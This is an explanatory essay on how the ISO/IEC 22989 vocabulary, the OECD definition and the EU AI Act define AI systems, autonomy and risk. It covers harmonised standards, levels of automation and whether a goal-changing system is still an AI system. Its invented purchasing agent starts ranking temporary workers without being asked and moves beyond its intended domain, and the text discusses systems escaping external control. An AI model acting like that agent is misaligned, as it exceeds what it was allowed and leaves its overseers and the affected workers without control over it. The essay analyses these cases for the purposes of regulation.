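# How definitions of AI decide which risks are regulated: ISO/IEC 22989, the OECD and the EU AI Act

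## What a definition does in an AI rule

Laws and technical standards on artificial intelligence (AI) usually open with a list of defined terms. These definitions determine which products the rule covers, who has duties for them and when those duties begin. The European Union (EU) published its AI Act, the first comprehensive law on AI, in July 2024. Under the Act, a company has to run a risk management process for a piece of software only if the software is an "AI system", the company has released it or put it to use in the EU, and its intended use belongs to a class that the Act calls high-risk. Software can do serious harm without meeting all three conditions. The Act's risk management process then doesn't apply, though other laws, such as those on product liability or data protection, may.

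Changing a legal definition can change which AI systems need the strictest treatment, even when the systems themselves stay the same. Under the EU AI Act, AI that works as a "safety component" of a product such as a toy or a medical device can be high-risk. In July 2026 the EU redefined that term through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the old wording risked classifying more systems as high-risk than the danger justified. AI now has a safety function only if its provider, the company that develops it and puts it on the market, intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. AI meant solely to assist users, improve performance or add convenience does not have a safety function. A law firm's summary, Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), adds that AI with these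 other purposes avoids automatic classification as high-risk only if its failure would create no health or safety risk.

### Who writes the vocabulary

Four bodies wrote or are writing the terms that matter most for the EU, and their texts differ in force.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) work on AI through a joint committee, SC 42. It first met in April 2018 and by late 2024 had more than 80 liaisons with other committees and organisations, according to its parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). National standards bodies supply SC 42's officers, including those of the United States, Canada, China, Japan and Ireland. The committee's vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, was published in July 2022 and describes AI systems in terms of objectives that humans set. The standard is voluntary, so it binds a company only when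 a contract, a certification scheme or a law incorporates it. Its stated scope is that it can help people write other standards and understand one another.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, defined an AI system in a Recommendation that its member governments adopted in 2019. An OECD Recommendation is a political commitment that courts don't enforce, so a company can ignore it without breaking the law. It has influence because governments copy its wording into their own rules.

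The EU AI Act, by contrast, is a regulation, so it binds companies in every member state directly, and authorities can fine those that break it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes EU laws, and the European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, amend and adopt them. The Commission's 2021 proposal dealt with AI systems and the risks of their use. Parliament and the Council then added, among other things, a chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Examples include OpenAI's GPTs and Google's Gemini.

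CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes the standards that companies can use to show they comply with the AI Act. These are voluntary too, but the Commission orders them and can give them a legal effect that no ISO standard has by itself. SC 42 has kept a working group for contact with JTC 21 under the Vienna Agreement, which lets ISO and CEN develop standards jointly.

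### From an ISO term to a presumption of conformity

Because of that cooperation, a term that SC 42 coined for voluntary use can have legal consequences in the EU. CEN approved the whole vocabulary as a European standard, EN ISO/IEC 22989:2023, on 26 June 2023 and made no changes to it, according to the endorsement notice in ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023). Approval obliged the standards bodies of 34 countries, including the United Kingdom and Türkiye, to make the text a national standard by December 2023 and to withdraw any conflicting national standards. This obligation applies only to standards bodies, so companies are still free to ignore the vocabulary. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2026) reproduces a corrected version from December 2025, which keeps the same European number.

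A standard must be harmonised to have legal effect. A harmonised standard is a European standard that CEN or CENELEC writes at the Commission's request to support a particular EU law. The Commission compares the finished text with the law and, if the text reflects the law accurately, has it referenced in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A company that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume it meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* also stresses that there is no presumption without the reference in the Official Journal.

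One standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, has become a harmonised standard. It covers quality management systems, the internal procedures a provider uses to make sure its products comply. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presented it in July as the first published standard in support of the Act. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation, it took effect on 14 October 2026, after the Commission's decision on it appeared in the Official Journal.

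CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft that JTC 21 released for comment in October 2025, uses very little of SC 42's vocabulary. It takes five entries from ISO/IEC 22989: inference, prediction, training, machine learning model and machine learning algorithm. Its definition of "AI system" comes from Article 3 of the AI Act, with "may" changed to "can" to follow the drafting conventions for standards. The draft has no entry for "agent" or "autonomy", both of which ISO/IEC 22989 discusses at some length. It also lists no normative references, the outside documents whose content becomes a requirement for anyone who claims to follow a standard, so the rest of the ISO vocabulary does not enter indirectly. The published version could differ on some of these points.

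Inference is probably the most important of the five borrowed terms. Under the Act, software must "infer" how to produce its outputs to count as an AI system. The draft includes ISO's definition of inference as reasoning that derives conclusions from known premises. Courts don't have to accept this definition, since the law outranks the standard, but people may still use it in daily compliance work.

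ISO/IEC 22989 has become a European standard, and a few of its entries appear in a harmonised standard. But the Commission has not cited ISO/IEC 22989 itself in support of the AI Act, so a company gains no presumption of conformity by adopting its definitions.

JTC 21 could have adopted ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's management standard for AI, but instead wrote what Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, calls a "home-grown European Standard". The draft's definition of "quality" may explain why. In ISO 9001, the general standard on quality management, quality includes the expectations of customers. The draft defines it as fulfilment of regulatory requirements, including those that protect health, safety and fundamental rights, so satisfying customers is not enough.

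Following a harmonised standard is optional. The draft lists the alternatives: common specifications that the Commission adopts, other standards, or the provider's own technical solution. A provider that relies on another standard, such as an ISO one, or on its own solution has to document and justify it, with objective evidence that it meets each requirement. The presumption saves a provider that work but does not affect whether the Act covers its product.

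Most of the planned standards are late. The Commission first requested them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025, which CEN and CENELEC missed. It renewed the request in 2025. The new deadline was August 2026 according to slides from the Council of the EU, but August 2025 according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026. CEN and CENELEC missed both dates. In October 2025 they agreed on what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes as an exceptional package of measures, including a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They aimed to have the key standards ready in the last quarter of 2026. By October 2026 all but EN 18286 were still in development.

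The Commission has not requested standards for general-purpose models. Instead, it points their makers to a Code of Practice, which it presents as a comparable tool, but the European Parliament notes that only harmonised standards carry a presumption of conformity.

The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has also scrutinised the drafting. Her office questioned the European Commission about how it reviews the making of AI standards, how transparent the process is and who can take part. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission for more transparency on 27 November 2026. Once the Commission cites a standard, the text determines much of what compliance requires in practice, even though the experts who wrote it do not pass laws.

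### The AI Act's layers after the Digital Omnibus

The Act regulates AI systems according to the risks of their use and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. Each set of rules has its own starting date, and the Digital Omnibus moved several of them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, Parliament and the Council adopted the Omnibus on 8 July 2026, and it came into force on 27 July. The recitals of the Omnibus cite several reasons for the change, including missing standards and member states' delays in setting up the authorities and assessment bodies that the Act needs.

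| Layer | What falls into it | When the rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Nine practices, such as social scoring, harmful manipulation and "nudification" apps | Eight since 2 February 2025; the ban on nudification and child sexual abuse material since 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose AI models | Models with broad capabilities; the most capable carry extra duties for "systemic risk" | Since 2 August 2025, with Commission fines possible since 2 August 2026; models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 |
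| Transparency | Systems that deal directly with people or generate content | Since 2 August 2026; since 2 December 2026 for the machine-readable marking of content by systems already on the market in August |
| High-risk systems, listed uses | Uses in areas such as education, employment, credit and critical infrastructure | From 2 December 2027, originally 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems, regulated products | AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028, originally 2 August 2027 |

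The layers can overlap. A recruitment chatbot may fall under the transparency rules because it talks to applicants and under the high-risk rules because it sorts them, while the company that made the underlying model has its own duties. Most systems belong to none of these layers. The European Commission's *AI Act* describes them as posing limited to no risk. Their providers and deployers (those who use a system professionally) have little to do under the Act beyond supporting AI literacy among their staff. The Omnibus reduced that duty from ensuring a sufficient level of literacy to taking measures that support it.

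As of December 2026, the high-risk rules do not yet apply to anyone. EN 18286 offers a presumption of conformity with duties that will begin a year from now at the earliest. The Omnibus also decided which law will govern the AI in a factory robot by editing a list of products. It moved machinery out of the group to which the high-risk rules apply directly. Mayer Brown explains that the Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write equivalent requirements into the separate law on machinery.

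### Five questions that decide whether a risk is regulated

Five questions determine whether a company must deal with a given risk, and the answer to each depends on how certain words are defined. The questions fit the AI Act most closely, but most of them apply in some form to any rule on AI.

1. Is the thing an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, as the rule defines them? Software that only carries out instructions people wrote in full generally falls outside the Act, however much damage it can do. The Act also treats a model and a system built on it as separate objects, with separate duties and often separate companies responsible for them.

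2. Has someone placed it on the market, or does an exclusion apply? Most duties begin when a company first makes a system or model available in the EU. For systems there is a second trigger, "putting into service", which includes a company's first use of a system that it built for itself. The Act leaves out systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, and those that people develop solely for scientific research.

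3. Which class do its purpose or capabilities put it in? For systems the answer depends largely on the "intended purpose", which is the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider's own paperwork thus goes a long way towards settling the class. For general-purpose models, capability takes the place of purpose.

4. Does a later change reopen the assessment? It does if the change is a "substantial modification": one that the provider did not foresee or plan in its first assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A provider that planned for a change from the start does not have to begin again. Change matters in a further way for older systems. Those already in service when the high-risk rules start to apply will come under them only if their design changes significantly afterwards, with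 special treatment for public authorities.

5. Must the risk process look for this kind of harm? A provider can owe a full risk assessment and still have no duty to consider a particular danger. The draft of EN 18286 defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and harm as damage to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the still unfinished standard for the risk process itself, centres on health, safety and fundamental rights. A danger that nobody can express in those terms has no obvious place in the file.

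The questions apply in sequence, and a single "no" can keep a risk out of the formal process. The consequences depend on which definition excludes the risk. If a product falls outside the definition of an AI system, the provider can ignore the Act altogether. If the gap is in the definition of harm, the provider can do everything the Act requires and still miss the danger.

### The purchasing agent

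An invented case helps to compare the texts. A company runs a purchasing agent, software built on a general-purpose AI model, and gives it a single instruction to keep the warehouse stocked at low cost. The agent checks stock levels, compares suppliers and places orders without human approval. It keeps notes on which suppliers deliver late and which give discounts, and reads them before the next order. When it lacks a tool, such as a program to compare freight prices, it writes one and keeps using it. For some jobs it calls other agents, including some run by other companies.

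After a few months, it also begins to rank the warehouse's temporary workers for shifts, because slow unloading adds to the cost of keeping the shelves full. It is still following the original instruction, which does not mention workers.

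## 2019 to 2022: AI defined by objectives that humans set

The OECD's Recommendation on AI, adopted in May 2019, defined an AI system as a "machine-based system" whose outputs serve "human-defined objectives". The outputs could be predictions, recommendations or decisions, and they had to affect a real or virtual environment. The OECD added that AI systems operate with varying levels of autonomy, but it did not define autonomy.

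Under the definition, people decide what the system is for and the machine works out what to output. For example, a bank sets the objective of reducing bad loans, and a credit-scoring program turns each applicant's data into a score. This was a fair description of most commercial AI in 2019, because a typical model did one task that its developers had chosen.

In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found that most of their definitions go back to the OECD. The OECD's expert group had borrowed from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which treats AI as the study of agents that perceive their surroundings through sensors and act on them through actuators. The group followed the textbook so closely that it gave "intelligent agent" as another name for an AI system. It also allowed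 people to serve as the sensors and actuators. A credit-scoring program cannot grant a loan, but the bank employee who does can count as its actuator.

The expert group's wording, as Sun and colleagues quote it, refers only to "a given set of Objectives", while the Recommendation includes the words "human-defined". The difference matters a good deal for software that can acquire new objectives while running, but hardly at all for a credit-scoring program, whose objective was clearly set by people. The OECD removed "human-defined" in 2023.

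### The Commission's list of techniques

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed an AI Act that set two conditions for software to count as an AI system. The software had to generate outputs for human-defined objectives, as in the OECD text, and its developers had to have used at least one technique listed in Annex I. The list covered machine learning, including deep learning; methods based on logic and knowledge, such as expert systems, which apply rules that human specialists supply; and statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods.

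A company can check its product against a list without deciding what intelligence is. But much ordinary software uses statistics or search. A spreadsheet that fits a trend line to last year's sales uses a statistical method, and a route planner uses search. Both produce predictions or recommendations for a purpose that somebody chose, so both arguably met the definition.

*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019), revised after the Commission published its proposal, assesses the proposal's definition among others. Schuett derived six requirements for legal definitions from EU and US law and from good legislative practice. A definition should not cover things that need no regulation, and it should not miss things that do. It should also be precise, understandable, easy to apply with the information people usually have, and flexible enough to allow for technical progress. Schuett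 found that existing definitions of AI covered too much, left gaps and were imprecise, and that it was debatable whether they were understandable or practicable. The phrase about human-defined objectives did not narrow them enough, since it also fits programs that play games.

Some engineers also objected to the breadth. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) reserves the term "AI" for software parts that nobody programmed explicitly and that are hard to interpret. An expert system with readable rules would not qualify, although Annex I named expert systems. This objection seems weaker than Schuett's, because an expert system that wrongly refuses people a benefit does the same harm even if readable rules make the mistake easier to find.

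The list, which the final Act omits, was also likely to become outdated. Schuett judged existing definitions flexible enough because some had lasted for decades and most did not depend on a particular technology. A list of techniques lacks that flexibility. The Commission had foreseen this, and its proposal would have let it update the annex without a new law. Until an update, products based on unlisted techniques would have stayed outside the Act, and each update could have brought existing products under it.

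Schuett proposed that legislators stop using the term "AI" to set the scope of a law. They would instead name the risk they want to reduce and regulate its main causes, which could be certain techniques (such as reinforcement learning), applications (such as facial recognition) or capabilities (such as physical interaction with the environment). Legislators would still need to list these and update the lists, but each item would be included because of a specific danger.

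### The entries of ISO/IEC 22989

SC 42's vocabulary, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), followed in July 2022. It keeps the OECD's reference to human objectives and has no list of techniques. Seven of its entries matter for agents and for systems that change.

An **AI system** (3.1.4) is an "engineered system" whose outputs, such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions, serve "a given set of human-defined objectives". Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries*, an annotated history of such definitions, suggests that "engineered" may be broader than the OECD's "machine-based", because an engineered system can include people. A note to entry 3.1.4 also refers to varying levels of automation, where the OECD wrote of varying levels of autonomy. This change fits the rest of the vocabulary, in which autonomy has a much narrower meaning.

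**Automation** (3.1.7) means that a process or system, "under specified conditions, functions without human intervention". **Autonomy** (3.1.5) further requires a system to be "capable of modifying its intended domain of use or goal" without outside intervention, control or oversight. A driverless taxi that carries passengers is automated. It would be autonomous in the ISO sense if it could decide to stop carrying passengers and deliver parcels instead.

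**Heteronomy** (3.1.16) is the counterpart of autonomy. A heteronomous system operates "under the constraint of external intervention, control or oversight".

An **AI agent** (3.1.1) is anything automated that perceives its surroundings, reacts to them and acts to achieve "its goals". The entry does not begin by classing an agent as an AI system, as the entries for expert systems, narrow AI and general AI do. Read literally, the definition covers a thermostat, which senses the temperature and switches the heating on to reach a set value.

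**Continuous learning** (3.1.9) is the incremental training of an AI system while it is in operation. **General AI** (3.1.14) is an AI system that handles "a broad range of tasks with a satisfactory level of performance". The standard gives artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a synonym, and the ordinary chatbots of 2026 meet this definition. According to a note, people often use AGI to mean a system that can do every task a human can.

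In its clause on AI terms, ISO/IEC 22989 defines a task as an action required to achieve a specific goal, and planning as computation that arranges actions to reach one, but it does not define "goal" or "objective". Schuett had already warned, following the legal scholar Matthew Scherer, that defining intelligence through goals only replaces one difficult term with another. The entries also say that AI systems serve "objectives" while autonomous systems and agents have "goals", without explaining whether the two words mean the same thing.

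### The levels of automation

Clause 5.13 of the standard arranges automation, heteronomy and autonomy in a table of levels, which other documents have since copied. For example, SPDX, a format for recording what a piece of software contains, uses the levels in *IsoAutomationLevel*, which lets a developer record how automated a system is. The ISO levels are as follows.

| Level | Name | What it means | Class |
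|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automation | An operator fully controls the system | Heteronomous |
| 1 | Assistance | The system helps an operator | Heteronomous |
| 2 | Partial automation | Some sub-functions run by themselves, but an external agent keeps control of the system | Heteronomous |
| 3 | Conditional automation | The system performs a specific function for a sustained period, and an external agent stands ready to take over | Heteronomous |
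| 4 | High automation | The system carries out parts of its mission without external intervention | Heteronomous |
| 5 | Full automation | The system can carry out its whole mission without external intervention | Heteronomous |
| 6 | Autonomy | The system can change its intended domain of use or its goals without external intervention, control or oversight | Autonomous |

The "external agent" in the table can be a person or another machine, so a level 3 system may have software as its supervisor.

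Levels 0 to 5 resemble the levels for self-driving cars in SAE J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE, whose highest level is full automation. SAE discourages the word "autonomous", which is among the deprecated terms in the contents list published by DIN, the German standards body. SAE reasons that even the most advanced driving systems do not govern themselves, because they follow algorithms and obey their users. ISO and IEC kept the word and used it for the level above full automation.

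The table combines two measures in one scale. Levels 0 to 5 are based on how much of the work the machine does, while level 6 is based on who decides what the work is. A program might need staff to carry out half of its mission and still be able to rewrite its goal without oversight.

The table also uses "heteronomous" more broadly than the term's definition allows. A fully automated system at level 5 counts as heteronomous even though it can complete its mission with no outside intervention. The likely reason, given in SPDX, is that outsiders set the goals at levels 0 to 5. The entry for heteronomy, however, requires outside intervention, control or oversight during operation. A machine that pursues a fixed goal with none of these is heteronomous under the table, but under the entries it is neither heteronomous, because nobody constrains it, nor autonomous, because it cannot change its goal.

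ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a later specification from the same committee, resolves the problem with the table by letting heteronomy range from direct control to no external control. However, this keeps little of the entry's wording.

Most writers on AI agents use "autonomy" for what ISO calls automation. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) defines autonomy as the ability to operate without human intervention or guidance and divides it into five levels. At level 5, the highest, the system performs all tasks without oversight or control. The compendium adds that no fully autonomous agents are in operation yet. The ISO table, by contrast, places level 5 in the heteronomous group.

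Authors who cite the ISO levels still tend to use "autonomous" in its everyday sense. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) lists the levels up to full automation but leaves out the only one that ISO calls autonomous. The list appears in a passage on supervising "autonomous AI systems", the paper's term for general-purpose AI that humans or weaker AI systems watch over.

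### Is a system that changes its goal still an AI system?

Under the ISO definition, an AI system generates outputs for human-defined objectives. An autonomous system can change its own goal, and if no human defined the new goal, then on a strict reading the system stops being an AI system. Any contract, certificate or rule that used the definition would then stop covering the system when people had most reason to worry about it.

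The entry's grammar and the specification on controllability both give the strict reading some support. The entry is in the present tense, and its words about objectives apply to generating outputs, not to engineering the system. The specification concludes from ISO/IEC's definition of controllability that an AI system "does not control itself but is controlled by an external agent". If that is true of every AI system, a system that escapes external control cannot be an AI system.

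"Human-defined" can be read as describing a system's design. Engineers built the system to serve certain objectives, and it is still an AI system when it stops serving them. Most words for artefacts are used this way. A brake that fails to stop the car is still a brake, and a safety rule for brakes would be useless if it covered only the ones that worked. Schuett found a similar flaw in definitions that require AI to achieve its goals, because they would exclude a self-driving car that cannot reliably identify pedestrians.

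Some definitions mention design explicitly. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is "designed to operate without user involvement", and uses the word "designed" because developers decide how much autonomy to allow. The ISO entry for AI systems uses only "engineered", which also implies design, but less clearly.

Other parts of the vocabulary fit the design reading better than the strict one. The standard defines continuous learning as something that happens to an AI system in operation, so the committee expected such systems to change and remain AI systems. The standard's life cycle runs through operation, continuous validation and re-evaluation to retirement, and has no stage at which a system stops being an AI system because of what it does.

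The controllability specification also defines an "out of control state", in which a system cannot listen for or execute feasible control instructions. It describes this as an unsafe state that a system can enter, which would make little sense if the system then stopped being an AI system. The listed causes are faults and limits, such as an interrupted connection, a defect, a lack of resources or a security problem. The list does not include a change of goal, but it is open-ended.

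The table of levels has autonomy as its top level, but this is weaker evidence than it looks that an AI system can be autonomous. According to the controllability specification, the table describes automated systems that "can potentially use AI", so not everything in it has to be an AI system. A note to the entry for AI systems allows them varying levels of automation, but the top level may not apply to them.

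One could also avoid the contradiction by giving different meanings to "objectives" and "goals", which the standard leaves undefined. "Objectives" would mean what people want from the system, and "goals" what the system actually pursues. A system could then change its goal while the human objectives, set out in the contract or the instructions, stayed the same, and an auditor could compare the two. This is a sensible way to use the words, but nothing in the standard's entries requires it.

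The design reading creates a problem when people deliberately build a system to choose its own goals. If "choose your own goals" counts as a human-defined objective, then nearly anything that people engineer has one, so "human-defined" excludes almost nothing. If it does not count, the system was never an AI system, and the definition again leaves out the systems that best fit level 6. A similar problem arises when one AI system builds another and gives it its objectives. Somebody probably set an objective earlier in the chain, but the entry contains no rule for how far back to look.

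On balance, the claim that a system stops meeting the ISO definition as soon as its goal drifts is hard to defend. It rests on one phrase and conflicts with how the standard treats learning and failure. The claim is stronger for systems that never had a specific human objective, but these were rare in 2022. The standard's weakness for drifting systems is more ordinary: as a vocabulary, it provides terms for a change of goal but does not require companies to look for one.

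### Whose goals an AI agent pursues

The entry for AI agents raises a related problem, because an agent acts to achieve "its goals". The phrase could mean goals that a user assigned, a developer built in, or the agent formed itself.

The older literature on agents helps only a little. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) collects definitions of the term, including an influential one from 1995 by Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings. They define agents as operating without direct intervention, interacting with other agents, responding to their environment, and taking the initiative in pursuing goals. The ISO entry also covers responding and pursuing goals, but it omits interaction with other agents and requires the agent to be automated instead of autonomous. An ISO agent therefore need not be able to change its goals, which suggests that "its" refers only to the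 goals the agent has, whatever their source.

*What is an intelligent system?* (2020) describes a system's own goals as those that the developer permanently included, such as safety objectives. These goals can conflict with the user's. For example, an autonomous car may follow traffic laws even when a passenger tells it to ignore them, because its developer built in that objective. The goals are the system's "own" only in the sense that they are separate from the user's, since a human still defined all of them.

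The more recent *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) calls an agent autonomous when no principal, meaning no person or organisation on whose behalf it acts, retains authority over its behaviour. The agent's goals may be self-generated, present from the start, or handed over entirely by someone else, because the definition depends only on whether anyone still holds a mandate that they can revoke.

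The 2026 proposal and the ISO entry each count some agents as autonomous that the other does not. An agent that invents a new goal while its owner keeps the power to stop it could be autonomous under the ISO entry if nobody was overseeing the change, but not under the proposal. An agent that somebody releases with a fixed goal and then gives up all authority over is autonomous under the proposal, but not under the ISO entry, because it cannot change that goal. Retained authority seems the more useful test for assigning responsibility, since an investigator can usually find out who was able to revoke an agent's access, while it is harder to find out where a goal came from.

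### The purchasing agent under the ISO entries

On its first day, the purchasing agent is an AI system because it is an engineered system that generates decisions to meet an objective the company set, keeping the warehouse stocked at low cost. It is also an AI agent because it senses stock levels and prices and acts on them by ordering goods. It places orders without human approval, so it can carry out its whole mission without intervention and belongs at level 5, full automation. If staff had to handle some purchases, level 4 would be more accurate. In either case, the company sets the goal, and the agent falls under heteronomous systems in the table.

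The purchasing agent probably also counts as narrow AI, which ISO/IEC define as an AI system focused on defined tasks to address a specific problem. The company set the agent up for purchasing, although its underlying model could also write poetry or translate contracts.

The agent records notes about suppliers, such as "this supplier delivers late", in a file that it reads before its next order. It has also written itself a freight program. Both change what the agent does, perhaps more than retraining would. But ISO/IEC 22989 defines training as determining or improving the parameters of a machine learning model. The agent does not change those parameters, so neither the notes nor the program count as training or continuous learning.

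When the purchasing agent calls agents that other companies run, those agents may also be AI systems. If their instructions come from the purchasing agent, a machine has set their immediate objectives. The human-defined objectives are further back, in the warehouse company's instruction or in the purpose for which the agents' own developers built them.

The ranking of temporary workers is hard to classify. The agent's goal has not obviously changed, since slow unloading adds to the cost of keeping the shelves full. But under the definition of autonomy, a system is also autonomous if it can modify its intended domain of use. The company intended the agent to buy goods, and the agent has moved into managing people. If nobody controlled or oversaw that step, the agent meets the definition and goes from level 5 to level 6, even though nobody designed it to.

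The company could contest this on two grounds. It could argue that its instruction covered the whole cost of stocking the warehouse, so unloading was always part of the domain. The classification would then depend on how broadly the instruction was worded, and an agent with a vaguer instruction could do more before it counted as autonomous. The company could also point to the word "intended" and argue that an agent can act outside the domain people intended but cannot change what they intended. That argument is too broad, because it would leave the "domain of use" half of the definition with almost no application.

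Oversight may be the company's better defence. If a manager receives a weekly log of the shift rankings, the company can argue that the change took place under external oversight and that the agent is still heteronomous. The entry does not specify whether the manager has to read the log or be able to undo what it records. On a generous reading, a company can keep almost any agent out of level 6 by giving someone access to a log and an off switch.

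Neither label has legal effect by itself, since the standard is voluntary. But if a company recorded "full automation" in its SPDX documentation at release, the entry would be outdated a few months later, and the company would learn this only if someone noticed the rankings.

### Who took over the wording

China published its own terminology standard for AI, GB/T 41867-2022, on 12 October 2022, according to the standards library NDLS, less than three months after the ISO text. Its wording on human-defined objectives is similar to ISO's, according to the survey by Sun and colleagues. The standard is voluntary for Chinese companies, as the "T" in its number indicates.

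Japan and South Korea adopted the ISO text itself. The Japanese version, JSA's *人工知能の概念及び用語* (2023), dates from August 2023, two months after the European adoption. NDLS lists a Korean version from December 2023.

Other ISO documents take their terms from the vocabulary in ISO/IEC 22989. The controllability specification makes it a normative reference, so anyone who claims to follow that specification has to use the vocabulary's definitions. ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024), on the safety of AI in road vehicles, has a clause relating its own layers to those of the vocabulary and of the older vehicle safety standards. The French edition of the vocabulary, ISO/IEC's *Concepts et terminologie relatifs à l'intelligence artificielle* (2022), is labelled "Document horizontal" in a version corrected in December 2025, which means it applies across many subjects. SC 42 has since worked on amendments to the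 vocabulary, which would therefore affect many documents.

A document can cite the vocabulary without using its concepts. *Autonomy*, a page in the US Oak Ridge National Laboratory's guidance on classifying technologies, cites ISO/IEC 22989 and expands on its definitions. But it uses "autonomy" to describe how people and machines share work, on a scale from 0 (a manual script) to 5 (a machine working alone), and does not include changing goals.

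The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made a more important change by dropping the requirement that humans define an AI system's objectives. The change appeared in its AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance published in January 2023 that many American organisations use. Sun and colleagues note that NIST described its definition of an AI system as adapted from both the OECD Recommendation of 2019 and ISO/IEC 22989. The opening words, "engineered or machine-based system", draw on both, and NIST used the OECD's "varying levels of autonomy" where ISO had written "automation". Both sources had required human-defined objectives, but NIST's definition refers only to "a given set of objectives", so a system can count as AI regardless of who defined them.

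## 2022 to 2024: The OECD and the EU drop "human-defined"

The Council of the EU removed "human-defined" in the position on the AI Act that it adopted on 6 December 2022, a month before NIST dropped the phrase. The European Parliament did the same in June 2023, and the OECD itself followed in November 2023. The final Act uses most of the OECD's new wording, so software can be an AI system in the EU even if no human defined its objectives.

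### The Council and Parliament rewrite the proposal

The Council mainly wanted a narrower definition. According to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), the text needed clear criteria to separate AI from "more classical software systems". The Council deleted Annex I, the Commission's list of techniques, and stated in the article that an AI system uses machine learning or approaches based on logic and knowledge. The Commission could still specify and update the techniques in these two categories.

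This narrowed the definition less than it might seem. Annex I had a third group of techniques, which included Bayesian estimation and search and optimisation methods. The Council removed the group, but its recitals, the numbered explanations that precede a law's articles, listed the same methods as examples of machine learning. The recitals also added an exclusion for systems that only execute "rules defined solely by natural persons", which probably narrowed the definition more. The employers' federation BusinessEurope (2022) praised the Council's decisions on the definition, although it remained "gravely troubled" by the overall direction of the Act.

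The Council did not explain why it removed "human-defined". In its version of Article 3(1), an AI system infers how to achieve "a given set of objectives", whoever gave them. But its recital 6 still described "final objectives given to them by humans". Recitals are not binding by themselves, but they guide courts in reading a law, so the phrase would have carried some weight. The word "final" leaves room for a system that works out intermediate goals for itself, as the purchasing agent did when it began to rank workers, but much less room for one whose ultimate goal did not come from a human.

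Parliament went further in its amendments of 14 June 2023, which the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sets beside the Commission's text. The amendments removed the techniques from Article 3(1), though a recital still discussed them, and added "explicit or implicit objectives". Another recital explained that AI systems can follow "explicit human-defined objectives" or implicit ones. Parliament thus still described explicit objectives as human-defined, but not implicit ones.

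Parliament also wanted the Act to address risks from "delegating control to AI systems", especially systems that can evolve after deployment. The final recital on the definition omits this reason for regulating AI. But Parliament's own version of Article 3(1) did not mention change after deployment, or even inference. Its wording would have covered any machine that generated predictions for some objective with a degree of autonomy, and only the recitals excluded simpler software.

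Another of Parliament's recitals would have counted a larger system as a single AI system if it could not function without its AI component. The purchasing agent's underlying model, its file of notes and the freight program it wrote would then have been one AI system, even though the freight program by itself may be ordinary software. Recital 12 of the final Act, which explains the definition of an AI system, contains no such rule.

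### What the OECD changed and why

The OECD's members had promised in 2019 to review their Recommendation within five years. They updated the definition before the full review, partly because of generative AI and partly because the EU and Japan were working on their own rules. The OECD gave a reason for each edit in a short explanation of the update. In the table below, struck-through words come from the 2019 text and bold words are new.

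| Wording | The OECD's reason |
|---|---|
| for ~~a given set of human-defined~~ **explicit or implicit** objectives | Developers may program objectives directly, leave them implicit in rules, or build a system that can learn new ones |
| ~~make~~ **infers, from the input it receives, how to generate** outputs | Input matters to how AI systems work, and both humans and machines can supply it |
| predictions, **content,** recommendations, or decisions | The Recommendation covers generative AI |
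| ~~influencing real~~ **that can influence physical** or virtual environments | Virtual environments are real too |
| ~~are designed to operate with varying~~ **vary in their** levels of autonomy | The old wording could suggest that a single system's level changes over time |
| **and adaptiveness after deployment** | Some systems continue to evolve in use, such as voice recognition that adjusts to its user |

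The OECD gives two examples of implicit objectives. A self-driving system may follow the traffic rules in its program without "knowing" that they are meant to protect lives. A large language model such as ChatGPT acquires its objectives partly by imitating human-written text and partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of its answers to train it further.

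These two cases differ more than their shared label suggests. Somebody intended to protect lives but left that aim out of the program, whereas the language model's developers chose a training method that may produce an objective none of them had in mind. The OECD's (2024) explanatory memorandum, published that March, also allows for objectives that are not fully known in advance, such as those of a recommender system that gradually learns what each user prefers.

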